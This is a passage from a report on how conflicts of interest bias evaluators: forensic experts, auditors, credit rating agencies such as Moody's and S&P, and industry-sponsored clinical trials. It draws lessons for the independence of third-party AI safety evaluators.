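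The bias was larger with the tool that left more to the experts' judgment, and this may be the most important result for AI evaluation. It suggests that verdicts about danger are more vulnerable to the bias than task scores are.

### Deliberate shading and sincere bias

An expert who favours a client may be doing so on purpose or may believe the result. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tried to separate the two by paying people for accurate private judgments.

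The experiment started with 139 professional auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five ambiguous accounting cases. Those told that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, against 21% for those told they were working for an outside investor. The auditors leaned this way even though they had reason to be careful. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form had the words "Auditor independence and bias" in its title.

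The next experiment put 112 paid volunteers into groups of four, made up of the buyer and seller of a fictional company and an agent for each. The agents first gave advice that both sides could see. Each agent then gave the experimenter a private estimate of the company's value, and earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of the value set by a panel of professors, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million, although agents who had only been slanting their public advice should have stopped doing so in private.

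Agents paid a fixed $9 were also biased, although they gained nothing if their client got a better price. Other agents earned more when their client did well, or could hope for a reward from the client afterwards, but neither arrangement made a significant difference to the private valuations. This is weak evidence that money doesn't matter, because there were only about nine agents for each combination of role and pay.

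The agents knew that they were biased but underestimated by how much. Buyers' agents thought that their role had lowered their valuations by an average of $0.13 million, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'. In a further experiment, in which every agent had a fixed fee, 57% bet that their valuations were within $1.5 million of the professors', but only 25% of all agents were that close.

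Some agents may have stuck to their public advice only to be consistent, and $3 is a weak incentive to reconsider. Their job was also to help one side in a negotiation, which is closer to consulting than to testing, so the result is most worrying for AI evaluators that also advise the developers they test.

### Why integrity rules and disclosure may not help

Rules can deter testers from softening results on purpose. A penalty gives them more to lose if they are caught, and a clear duty of honesty makes it harder to pretend that a softened result is acceptable. Neither has much effect on a tester who sincerely believes the softened result and so thinks it is already following the rules. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls this "moral seduction": professionals often don't realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised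 them.

The forensic experts seem to fit this description. After the experiment, the researchers sent the experts their scores so they could see how they compared. According to Pacific Standard, those in the public sector still thought private practitioners were the ones at risk, and older experts blamed younger ones. "Basically everybody thought it was somebody who was unlike them," Murrie said.

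Short tested whether a reminder of an expert's duties reduces the bias. All 38 participants read a police interrogation and material from the defence, and some also read about the duty of expert witnesses. The reminder did not reduce the bias, though with so few people only a large improvement would have shown up.

Disclosure relies on readers to correct for the bias. To do this well they need to know how large it is, but even the person making the judgement tends to underestimate it. Decision Science News summarised work by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, who found that disclosure might also increase bias, because advisers who have admitted a conflict feel morally licensed to give slanted advice.

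Back-checks avoid this problem because a second measurement exposes a wrong figure whether or not the auditor believed it. Paying for accuracy is less certain to work. It seems to have helped in Gujarat, where auditors could stop making up numbers, but the agents who valued the fictional company couldn't shed their bias even when paid to.

### Later experiments on allegiance

Later researchers have had mixed success in reproducing the bias. In an experiment by Bradley McAuliff and Jeana Arter, 25 experts read a police interview with an allegedly abused child. They tended to favour the side that had hired them. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* reports that this was more likely when the evidence wasn't blatantly flawed.

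*The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) describes two other teams that used the same letters from lawyers to put participants on one side of a case. Only one team found that this biased participants. Otzipka and Volbert ran their own experiment in Germany with 159 people who knew how to assess a witness's credibility, more than half of them students. Those working for the alleged victim rated the credibility of the allegations at about 27 out of 100 on average, against about 20 for those working for the defence, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The two groups differed slightly in which evidence they considered most important. A structured method for weighing rival explanations made no significant difference to either result.

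The German ratings may have been close together because experts there learn to rule out every other explanation before they believe a witness, which would keep all the scores low. A firm rule about the burden of proof might protect AI evaluators in a similar way, but this experiment didn't test that.

### Job offers and purchases

None of these experiments randomly assigned testers to be offered a job by the client or bought by one. The closest case is in the valuation experiment, where some agents' clients could reward them afterwards with up to $10 of future business. Only 17% of these agents endorsed the client's own valuation without changes, compared with 50% of those on a fixed fee. Most of the changes suggested by the agents who could be rewarded pushed the price further in the client's favour. Each pay group had fewer than 20 agents, so this is only a hint that the prospect of future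 rewards makes people more partisan.

The Gujarat trial provides even less evidence about ownership. The researchers could send any participating audit firm to any plant because the firms sold their services to many clients. If a plant had owned its auditor, a flat fee from a central pool would have done little to make the auditor independent of it. Researchers could in principle randomise job offers, but no developer will let random assignment decide whether it buys a testing company. Evidence about purchases has to come from comparing testers before and after a sale, but the buyer may have chosen a tester that was already changing.

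## Statistical studies of credit rating agencies

Credit ratings suit before-and-after comparisons because two agencies usually rate the same corporate bond. If something changes at only one agency, the gap between their ratings should change too. This method, called difference-in-differences, cancels out anything that affects both agencies equally, such as a recession, but not other events that affected only one of them at about the same time.

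Researchers have used this method and similar ones to study fees, ownership and hiring separately. They usually measure differences in notches, which are steps on a scale of 21 grades. At Moody's, the scale runs from Aaa, the safest, down to C.

### The switch from charging investors to charging issuers

Rating agencies sold their ratings mainly to investors until the 1970s. In 1909 John Moody published a book that gave letter grades to most listed railroad bonds, as Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2023) describe in *The Value of Ratings*. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and its main rival, Standard & Poor's (S&P), followed in July 1974. A common explanation for the change is that photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying for them.

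For four years, Moody's charged issuers while S&P still charged investors. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave the same bond a higher rating than S&P did. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose to match Moody's.

The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category. This was worth about a tenth of a percentage point in interest, or $51,000 a year to the average issuer in 1974.

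Fees are the most likely explanation for the rise in S&P's ratings, which occurred only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. The main alternative is that something else changed at S&P in 1974, but a general change, such as a more optimistic head of ratings, should have raised the other bonds' ratings too. The evidence is limited to one switch by one agency.

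A higher rating isn't necessarily wrong. Some economists defend issuer payment by arguing that paying clients share confidential information, which could make their ratings more accurate. Better information should lower some ratings and raise others, unless clients share only good news. Looking at which bonds default is a more direct way to tell whether the higher ratings are accurate.

### Checking generous ratings against defaults

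Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* describes a study of India by Ramin Baghai and Bo Becker. Indian rating agencies also sell other services to the companies they rate, and since 2010 they have had to disclose which clients buy them. Baghai and Becker compared the ratings that different agencies gave the same debt. Agencies that sold the issuer other services rated its debt 0.3 notches higher than agencies that didn't, and the gap grew with the size of the fees.

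Within each broad rating category, issuers that bought other services were also more likely to default within a year. If the agencies had raised these ratings because they knew their clients better, the clients should have defaulted no more often than other issuers with the same rating.

It is less certain that the fees cause the inflated ratings. A company might buy services from whichever agency already has the highest opinion of it. Its rating would still be too high, but the agency's optimism would have led to the fees.

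*Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) found that companies that had been with an agency longer had better ratings than otherwise similar companies, but didn't default less often. The ratings advantage was larger among companies with more reason to pressure the agency or manipulate the information they gave it. However, companies that dislike their ratings may leave, so the long relationships that remain could be the ones in which the agency was generous from the start.

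Investors in Mählmann's study partly corrected for this by paying less for the bonds of long-standing clients. In *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (2020, revised 2025), Herpfer and Maturana found something similar among banks. They studied loans whose interest rate rises if the borrower's credit rating falls. Agencies were slower and less likely to downgrade borrowers when a downgrade would raise the rate, especially if the borrower was one of their most profitable clients.

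The harm a downgrade would do to the borrower might explain why an agency hesitates in such cases, but not why it hesitates more over its most profitable clients. The banks that made these loans took the conflict into account when setting prices, and they sold loans more often when the conflict was greater. Users of ratings who spot an unreliable one may therefore protect themselves by passing the risk to someone else.

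### Competitors that issuers can hire and competitors they can't

*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that the quality of ratings fell as competition increased. Ratings at Moody's and S&P rose as a third agency, Fitch, became a serious competitor. They also became less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded, and worse at predicting default.

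Becker and Milbourn's result agrees with the model by Camanho and colleagues, in which competition usually increases ratings inflation. The result would be misleading if Fitch had gained the most share in markets where rating standards were already falling for other reasons.

Competition from Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, had a different effect. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality*, compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones started covering it. S&P's ratings became more responsive to credit risk, and its rating changes conveyed more information. However, Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover. If it chose ones that investors were starting to worry about, S&P might have paid more attention to them anyway.

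The two competitors may have affected S&P differently because issuers could hire Fitch but not Egan-Jones. An issuer that disliked S&P's rating could give its business to Fitch, so Fitch's growth gave S&P a reason to be lenient. Egan-Jones's customers were investors, who could compare its ratings with S&P's and more easily spot a lenient one. The engineering colleges that rechecked pollution readings in Gujarat provided a similar check.

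For AI, this suggests that a second evaluator is most useful if the developer doesn't choose it. If developers can choose between the two, adding a second evaluator could make both more lenient.

An agency that charges investors isn't necessarily more accurate than one that charges issuers. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones, which charges investors, with three agencies that charge issuers. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. The agencies differ in many ways besides who pays them, so this comparison is weaker evidence of the effect of payment than S&P's switch in 1974.

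Investors also have a stake in ratings. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports that on at least three occasions Sean Egan, the founder and main analyst of Egan-Jones, learned whether a client had bet on a company's success or failure. An analyst who knows that can guess which rating the client would prefer.

### Insurers that want a high rating

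Some investors want inflated ratings on the bonds they buy. American insurers can hold less capital against highly rated bonds, so an insurer can benefit from a generous rating even if it knows the bond is risky. Many insurers now use private ratings, which the public can't see. According to *Private Credit* (2026), a paper from the rating agency KBRA, researchers at Columbia Business School found that insurers' holdings of privately rated bonds grew from $46 billion in 2018 to $481 billion in 2025, or 12.2% of their bond portfolios.

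The Columbia study, *Rating Without Market Discipline*, covered more than $4 trillion of assets. According to Institutional Investor, it found that when a bond moved from the regulators' own rating office to a private rating, the rating was over four times as likely to rise as to fall. Some of this imbalance could arise even if the agencies are honest. If an insurer seeks a private rating only when it thinks the regulators were too strict, or keeps one only when it is higher, most changes will be upward.

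But the study also found that insurers later wrote down privately rated bonds more often than publicly rated bonds with the same grade. Insurers may have sought private ratings for riskier bonds, but accurate ratings should still have reflected the extra risk. KBRA, which sells private ratings, dismissed the paper as "much ado about nothing".

An earlier review by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which sets standards for state regulators, compared 109 private ratings with those its own staff assigned. The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* (2026) reports that the private ratings were three notches higher on average. The association retracted the review after the industry objected.

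In *Market Knows Best*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Drexler and Polacek (2026) also found a gap equivalent to three notches, but they attribute a substantial part of it to these bonds being harder to sell. Treating the whole gap as hidden default risk would therefore overestimate how far the agencies had inflated their ratings.

Private ratings suggest that the people who use an evaluation do not always want it to be accurate. A company that needs an AI safety certificate to satisfy a regulator or an insurer may want a lenient evaluator as much as the developer does. Publishing the result would at least let other people check it.

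### Moody's before and after its flotation

The evidence on ownership mostly concerns Moody's. The publisher Dun & Bradstreet owned the agency from 1962 until October 2000, when it spun Moody's off as a company listed on the New York Stock Exchange. S&P remained a division of another publisher, McGraw-Hill, so it can serve as a comparison.

Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2012), in *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?*, studied new corporate bonds that both Moody's and S&P had rated. Their sample included 5,722 bonds from the five years before Moody's went public in 2000 and 2,783 from the five years after, excluding 2000 itself. Moody's was stricter than S&P by an average of 0.30 notches before it went public, and more lenient by an average of 0.29 notches afterwards.

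Moody's ratings rose by nearly 0.6 notches relative to S&P's, or about 0.85 after Kedia and colleagues adjusted for differences in the bonds and their issuers. S&P's ratings did not change significantly, so most of the shift came from Moody's. Moody's became relatively more lenient with large issuers and with companies close to qualifying for a higher rating, where leniency would have been most valuable to either the agency or the client.

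The flotation was a single event, and other changes at Moody's may also have affected ratings. The agency gave its senior executives shares and options at that time and promoted managers who cared more about market share. The flotation may have affected ratings through these changes, but similar managers might have risen without it. However, Kedia and colleagues found a significant shift between 1999 and 2001 alone, which makes a slow, unrelated change a less likely explanation.

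Their method also can't show whether Moody's ratings became less accurate, because it compares them only with S&P's. Moody's may have been too strict in the 1990s. In 1994 a trade magazine ran an article about the agency headlined "Why Everyone Hates Moody's".

When Moody's went public, it gained shareholders who wanted more revenue, and that revenue came from its clients. The flotation didn't put the agency under the control of a company it rated, so the closest parallel in AI is an evaluator that takes venture capital or sells shares to the public. An evaluator could face this kind of pressure even if no developer owned a share of it.

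### Companies that Moody's shareholders had invested in

A later study by the same researchers is closer to the case of a developer owning an evaluator. After the flotation, Moody's had two large, stable shareholders, the investment companies Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors. On average they held 16.4% and 6.9% of its shares between 2001 and 2010. They also held stakes in many other companies, some of which Moody's rated.

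*Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) studied 9,550 new bonds from that decade. Relative to S&P, Moody's rated companies 0.467 notches higher if either shareholder had an important investment in them. The advantage was greater when the investment was larger or older, and when the company was linked to Berkshire, the larger shareholder.

Kedia and colleagues estimated that a Moody's rating one notch higher saved the issuer of an average bond about $400,000 a year in interest. If the saving is proportional to the number of notches, the advantage for linked companies was worth a little under $190,000 a year per bond.

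Moody's was also slower than S&P to downgrade linked companies' bonds. When both agencies made the same downgrade, Moody's made it 71 days later. The two agencies did not differ significantly in how quickly they made upgrades.

Kedia and colleagues tested two other explanations and found support for neither. One is that Berkshire and Davis were good at picking companies, and Moody's noticed the same strengths. But they found that Moody's hadn't favoured the same companies before the flotation, when Berkshire and Davis weren't yet its large shareholders. The other is that Moody's had better information about these companies. But a higher rating from Moody's didn't go with a lower expected chance of default, and the price of insurance against default didn't react more strongly when Moody's changed these companies' ratings.

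The study's weakness is that there were only two such shareholders, and it doesn't show how either could have influenced an analyst. Warren Buffett, who ran Berkshire, testified that he did not know how Moody's assigned its ratings. But analysts could have known whom a downgrade would hurt without hearing from Berkshire, because the holdings were public and the rated companies had a reason to mention their investors.

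This is worrying for AI because a partial stake seems to have been enough to cause the problem. Anthropic's standard that evaluators should own no equity in a company they assess covers the opposite case, where the evaluator owns part of the developer. At Moody's the problem came from the evaluator's own shareholders, so a reader would also need to know who owns the evaluator and what else those owners have invested in.

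There is very little evidence on what happens when a company with a direct interest in the ratings buys an agency outright, partly because regulators have resisted such purchases. When Security Pacific Bank proposed to buy Duff and Phelps in 1984, the Federal Reserve ruled that the agency would have to stop issuing public ratings, because the bank would in effect be rating its own borrowers.

### Analysts who joined the companies they rated

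*Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) studied analysts who left rating agencies for companies they had rated. It compared their ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies, and found that the analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before changing jobs. It found no evidence that they inflated their ratings of other companies.

Judging by market measures of the companies' credit quality, the analysts' ratings became less informative. They should have become more informative if the analysts had simply learned good news about their future employers. But an analyst may come to admire a company and therefore both rate it highly and want to work there, without deciding to trade a rating for a job. That rating would also be too high, but a rule against corrupt bargains would not catch the analyst.

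*The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2019) found that banks hire accurate analysts. Kempf followed 245 analysts at Moody's who worked on 24,406 ratings of securitised debt between 2000 and 2009. Securitised debt is made by pooling loans such as mortgages and selling investors a claim on the payments. About 27% of the analysts left for prestigious investment banks that arranged such deals.

Kempf measured an analyst's accuracy by how many notches Moody's later moved the ratings, usually over three years. A separate team at Moody's made these changes, so analysts couldn't hide their mistakes by leaving a bad rating unchanged. She compared analysts who rated the same type of security at the same time, because some types were much harder to rate than others.

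In any given period, the average analyst had about a 7% chance of moving to one of these banks. For an analyst who was one standard deviation more accurate, the chance was 5.5 percentage points higher. Kempf got a similar result when she measured accuracy by investors' actual losses, which nobody at Moody's could influence.

Banks might hire the more talented analysts without the prospect of a job making anyone work harder, so Kempf also looked at times when an analyst's chance of getting a bank job changed. This happened when banks had more positions to fill, or when colleagues who had joined Moody's in the same year but rated other kinds of security left for banks and could help the analyst to follow them. When the chance of being hired rose by one standard deviation, accuracy improved by 38% to 44%. This supports the theory that the prospect of a job makes testers stricter with themselves,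 as long as colleagues' departures didn't affect an analyst's work in some other way.

### How both studies can be right

Kempf's data also contain signs of favouritism. Analysts who were optimistic about a particular bank's deals were more likely to get a job at that bank, although analysts who were optimistic in general were no more likely to get a bank job. ProMarket reports that analysts who left for banks became less accurate about their future employers' securities during their last year at Moody's, which is consistent with Cornaggia and colleagues' results.

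A small amount of favouritism has little effect on an analyst's average. Suppose an analyst rates 50 deals and is wrong by an average of 2 notches, while colleagues are wrong by an average of 2.7. Two of the deals come from the analyst's future employer, and the analyst overrates each of those by one notch more than usual. This raises the analyst's average error from 2 notches to only 2.04. The analyst would still look unusually accurate in a study of all 50 ratings, even though a study of the future employer's deals would find a full extra notch of inflation.

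The overall effect of job prospects therefore depends on how often analysts join companies they have recently rated. This was uncommon in Kempf's sample. In an earlier draft, Kempf (2017) counted 66 analysts who joined a prestigious investment bank, only 14 of whom had rated the bank's deals during their last year at Moody's. The other 52 had little opportunity to favour their future employer, but their general record could still help them get the job.

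Only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI models, so an AI tester who joins one of them has probably worked on its models recently. That makes Cornaggia and colleagues' result more relevant than it would be in an industry with dozens of possible employers. Developers may also find it harder than banks did to judge a tester's general accuracy.

Kempf's measure also can't detect a bias that all the analysts shared, because it compares them with colleagues who used the same methods. On average, Moody's had to move the ratings in her sample by 2.69 notches within three years. The analysts whom banks hired may have been the best in a department whose ratings were generally poor.

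Neither study measures what analysts do after they leave. A bank may value a former analyst for knowing how to design deals that just qualify for a high rating. A tester who moves to an AI developer could use similar knowledge to fix flaws or to prepare a model for upcoming tests.

Agencies can also reward leniency through their own promotions. Kisgen, Osborn and Reuter, in *Analyst Promotions within Credit Rating Agencies*, found that Moody's was more likely to promote accurate corporate bond analysts but less likely to promote those who made frequent downgrades. Analysts who were accurate without being too negative were about twice as likely to be promoted. Frequent downgraders may have had other faults that weren't recorded in the data, but this pattern would give ambitious analysts a reason to avoid downgrades even if they didn't plan to leave.

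### Commercial pressure on rating models before 2008

Investigations after the financial crisis found that clients had pressed the agencies over their methods as well as individual ratings. Much of this pressure concerned residential mortgage-backed securities and collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which often repackaged pieces of those securities. These products were newer than corporate bonds and harder to assess, so the agencies had more freedom in how they modelled them.

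Kedia and colleagues quote evidence from the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission and a Senate subcommittee. In one email, an S&P employee proposed a meeting about "adjusting criteria" for CDOs of real estate assets because of the "ongoing threat of losing deals". In another, a UBS banker warned a senior S&P manager about a stricter model for mortgage securities. The banker had heard the model could put S&P's ratings five notches below Moody's, and predicted it would kill S&P's business in home loans.

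An agency therefore risked losing business if it adopted a stricter model while its competitor kept a more lenient one. It could loosen its criteria without having to tell any analyst to falsify a rating, and analysts could then apply those criteria honestly to every deal.

Moody's changed its analysts as well as its methods. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Kedia and colleagues cite, a manager named Brian Clarkson quadrupled the agency's share of the market for rating mortgage securities. He did so by dismissing or transferring nearly all the analysts in the group and bringing in others who would use a new and possibly more lenient method. Mark Froeba, a former Moody's analyst, testified that banks had learned they could ask for a particular analyst they considered "flexible" to handle all their deals.

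Performance reviews at the rating agencies covered both revenue and the quality of ratings. Revenue was visible immediately, but a wrong rating could take years to discover. Former employees said that managers therefore gave more weight to revenue. An AI evaluator would have the same difficulty rewarding staff for correct judgements about catastrophic risk.

The agencies' leaders disputed this account. Raymond McDaniel, Moody's chief executive, said he saw no particular change in its culture after the flotation. Clarkson blamed unforeseen conditions in the housing market and said the ratings had been the agency's best opinion at the time. Some witnesses against Moody's had left the company and may have had grievances. The emails are stronger evidence because the people who wrote them weren't explaining a disaster after the fact, though a few emails can't show how often pressure succeeded.

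Statistical evidence on these methods is consistent with the emails but doesn't settle the question either. Kempf cites John Griffin and Dragon Tang, who found that a major agency's CDO ratings often departed from the results of its own main model. Such departures could come from sound judgement about things the model left out, or from a wish to please the client.

Money and Banking also describes a study by Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Hund of bonds that Moody's rated between 1980 and 2010. Structured products, which include mortgage securities and CDOs, were the agency's largest source of revenue from 2000 to 2008. They defaulted far more often than other debt with the same ratings, and Moody's downgraded them more than ten times as often as it upgraded them. Bonds from public bodies provided the least revenue and defaulted much less often than their ratings implied. The housing crash would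 have hurt the ratings of mortgage products even without pressure from clients, so this comparison can't separate the effects of commercial pressure from those of a bad forecast.

The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends issuer payment by pointing out that even among mortgage securities and CDOs, higher-rated products defaulted less often over ten years. This means the agencies ranked the products in roughly the right order, but investors can still be harmed if the grades are too high. If a pension fund may buy anything above a certain grade, and an agency using a lenient model rates every product three notches higher, the fund will buy products it should have avoided even though their order hasn't changed. An AI evaluator could likewise rank ten models correctly from safest to most dangerous but set the threshold for "high risk" so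 high that none of them reaches it.

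## Reviews of sponsored clinical trials and their contracts

Clinical trials are better than credit ratings for studying choices of method, such as where to set a threshold, because every trial has a written plan. Researchers who obtain the plan can compare it with what was later published. A trial's sponsor is the company or public body that takes responsibility for it and usually pays for it.

### From the drug maker to the journal

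When a drug maker sponsors a trial, it usually writes the protocol, a plan that sets out which patients the trial will enrol, what treatments they will get, what the researchers will measure and how they will analyse the results. The drug maker may then hire a contract research organisation (CRO) to run the trial.

The contract research organisation (CRO) signs up hospitals and clinics, where doctors recruit patients, treat them and record what happens. Its staff check these records and combine them into a single database, which statisticians at the CRO or the drug maker analyse. The resulting paper usually lists some of the doctors as authors, but other people may have done much of the work. *Ghost authorship in industry-initiated randomised trials* found that 33 of 44 Danish trials gave no credit to someone who had written the protocol, analysed the data or written the paper. In 31 of them,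 the uncredited person was a statistician.

In a sponsored drug trial, doctors normally have the records of their own patients, but the combined data usually belong to the drug maker. Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021), in *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, used freedom of information requests to get the documents of 42 trials that Danish ethics committees had approved in 2012 and 2013. Industry was the sole or main sponsor of 32 of these. The company owned all the data in 19 of them, and the documents for the other 13 didn't show clearly who did.

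An earlier survey of American academic medical centres, described in a Duke Health news release, found that at the median centre only 1% of contracts guaranteed authors independent access to all the data from a multi-site trial. A doctor who treated 20 of a trial's 600 patients can't tell from those 20 whether the published average is right. The journal can check even less, because it typically receives only the paper.

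### The growth of contract research

*Truly independent research?* (Lenzer, 2008) reports that there were only a handful of contract research organizations (CROs) in 1980. In 1993 drug companies spent $1.6 billion, or 28% of their research money, on CROs. By 2003 CROs were earning $7.6 billion and were involved in 64% of phase 1 to 3 trials, the human testing that normally comes before a drug's approval.

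Universities had previously done much of this work. Pharmaceutical Executive's *Article questions contract research* reports that academic centres' share of the industry's spending on clinical research fell from 80% in 1991 to 40% in 1998. CROs could recruit patients faster, and often more cheaply. A former head of GlaxoSmithKline told *Fortune* that a trial cost $3,000 per patient in Romania and $30,000 in the United States.

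In *The Contract Research Organization and the Commercialization of Scientific Research* (2005), Philip Mirowski and Robert Van Horn argued that the contract research organization had replaced the university as the typical home of commercial science. They thought this affected who did the work, who controlled the release of results, and who counted as an author.

Azoulay (2003), in *Acquiring Knowledge Within and Across Firm Boundaries*, studied projects at 53 drug makers and found that they tended to outsource trials that mainly involved collecting data and to run in-house those that depended more on specialist knowledge. This fits the economic argument for in-house AI testing.

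### Trials that the manufacturer pays for

The current version of Cochrane's review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) combines evidence from 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. Sismondo (2021), in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, puts the total number of trials covered by these papers at more than 8,000.

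Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if half of the other studies had favourable results, about 64% of the industry-sponsored ones would. Industry-sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (interval 1.19 to 1.51). Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

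Poor technique doesn't explain the difference. Industry-sponsored studies did about as well as the others on standard checks, such as whether the researchers assigned patients to treatments properly. They did better on blinding, or keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their own results less often.

Sponsors could get more favourable results even if every trial were fair, because they may fund trials they expect to succeed. A drug maker may run a large trial only if earlier results were promising, while a public funder may prefer questions whose answers are less certain.

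This can't be the whole explanation, because rival companies have compared the same drugs and each has found its own to be better. Stephan Heres and colleagues (2006) reviewed trials that compared newer antipsychotics with each other. In 90% of the 33 trials paid for by drug companies, the overall result favoured the sponsor's drug. If olanzapine does better than risperidone in one company's trials and worse in another's, the trials must differ in some way that affects the results.

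More recent figures favour sponsors at least as strongly. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Researchers probably cite successful trials more than failures, so both figures are likely higher than they would be for trials in general.

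### How a fair-looking trial can favour its sponsor

A sponsor can make a favorable result more likely without falsifying data, most simply by testing its product against a weak competitor. Helle Krogh Johansen and Peter Gøtzsche found that in trials of the antifungal drug fluconazole, most patients given the rival drug, amphotericin B, took it by mouth, although the body absorbs very little of it that way. *Research integrity and pharmaceutical industry sponsorship*, an editorial that cites their work, compares trusting such trials to buying an expensive washing machine because its manufacturer tested it against others and declared it the best.

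The dose of the rival drug can also bias a trial. A low dose makes the drug look ineffective, while a high one causes more side effects. Heres and colleagues listed dosing among the possible sources of bias in the antipsychotic trials.

The sponsor can also choose what to measure. Lisa Bero, one of the Cochrane reviewers, gave Lenzer the example of a trial that measures pain on a scale the funder developed and nobody has validated. A sponsor can also measure many things and emphasise whichever turned out best. Suppose a drug does nothing and a trial measures ten unrelated outcomes. With the usual statistical test, the drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing to help on any one of them, so the chance that it appears to help on at least one is:

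1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 22%

With 20 outcomes, the chance is about 40%. Outcomes in real trials are usually related, which makes a lucky result less likely, but researchers can also choose among different time points and groups of patients.

A trial's design can also favour a drug whose maker isn't paying for the trial. The Duke Clinical Research Institute, a university-based CRO, ran a publicly funded trial of the antidepressant fluoxetine (Prozac) in adolescents. Lenzer reports that the lead researcher and five co-authors had received funding from Eli Lilly, the drug's maker, and that the institute had other contracts with the company.

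Among the patients who didn't know whether they were taking fluoxetine or a placebo, the drug did no better than the placebo on a key depression scale. In the other two groups, patients who knew they were taking the drug did better than those who knew they weren't. But expecting a treatment to help can make people feel better, so this comparison favoured the drug. Robert Temple of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, called the design "bizarre". Nobody can tell whether the researchers' ties to Lilly influenced the design.

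Standard quality checks are poor at detecting this problem, because a trial can be carried out perfectly and still compare a drug with a weak treatment. Medical Xpress (2017) reports Bero's concern that no standard tool for assessing bias takes industry sponsorship into account. An AI evaluation would have the same flaw if its tasks were so hard that even a dangerous model would fail them.

### What the contracts allow

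Sponsors often have a contractual say in what doctors publish. Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2006), in *Constraints on publication rights in industry-initiated clinical trials*, compared the protocols of 44 industry trials approved in Denmark in 1994 and 1995 with the published papers. In 22 of the protocols, the sponsor owned the data or had to approve the manuscript, and another 18 had other constraints on publication. None of the papers mentioned these constraints.

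In 16 of the trials, the sponsor could see the results as they came in, and in another 16 it could stop the trial at any time for any reason. A sponsor with both powers could stop while its drug happened to be ahead. Paludan-Müller and colleagues cite a review which found that trials stopped early for apparent benefit exaggerated the effect by 29%, compared with trials of the same treatment that weren't.

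According to Gornall's *Industry attack on academics* (2009), the Danish drug industry's trade body responded to the 2006 paper by formally accusing its authors of scientific misconduct. But Kasenda and colleagues found similar restrictions elsewhere. In *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, they examined protocols that ethics committees, mainly in Switzerland and Germany, had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of the 456 protocols that mentioned a publication agreement, 86% gave the company the right to review or reject papers. Only about a quarter of the published papers mentioned such an agreement.

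The later Danish trials were little different. Paludan-Müller and colleagues found explicit limits on publication in 29 of the 32 trials with industry as the sole or main sponsor. In half of all 42 trials the sponsor could delay publication, and in 13 it could require changes to the paper. None of the consent forms told patients about these restrictions.

These counts combine weak and strong restrictions. A company that can read a paper a month before publication has much less power than one that can block it. The documents also don't show how often companies used their rights. Even when a company doesn't use them, authors who know it can object may leave something out. Similarly, a contract that lets an AI developer redact an evaluator's report doesn't show how often the developer does so, or what the evaluator leaves out in anticipation.

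American medical schools have said they would refuse the harshest terms in sponsors' contracts. Michelle Mello and colleagues (2005) surveyed the administrators who negotiate these contracts at 107 medical schools, and about 85% said they wouldn't let a sponsor revise a paper or decide whether to publish it. California Healthline's *Many Medical Schools Allow Broad Pharmaceutical Industry Involvement in Clinical Research* reports that 93% would refuse a contract that kept researchers from publishing negative results.

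They disagreed about milder terms. Half would let the sponsor draft the paper, while 40% would not. About a quarter would let the sponsor insert its own statistical analysis, and many others weren't sure.

The survey and the European protocols may both be accurate, because a university can refuse to give a sponsor a veto but still let it review and delay papers. The administrators were also describing their own standards and had some reason to present them favourably. According to PsychiatryOnline's *Varying Standards Characterize Industry-Academia Relationship* (2005), industry provided about 70% of the funding for American drug trials, so a university that insisted on better terms risked losing work to another university or a commercial CRO.

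### Antidepressant trials that journals never published

Missing results are usually hard to count, but American drug companies have to give the FDA the results of the trials they run to get a drug approved. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Erick Turner and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the medical literature.

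| FDA's judgement of the trial | Published as positive | Published as negative | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
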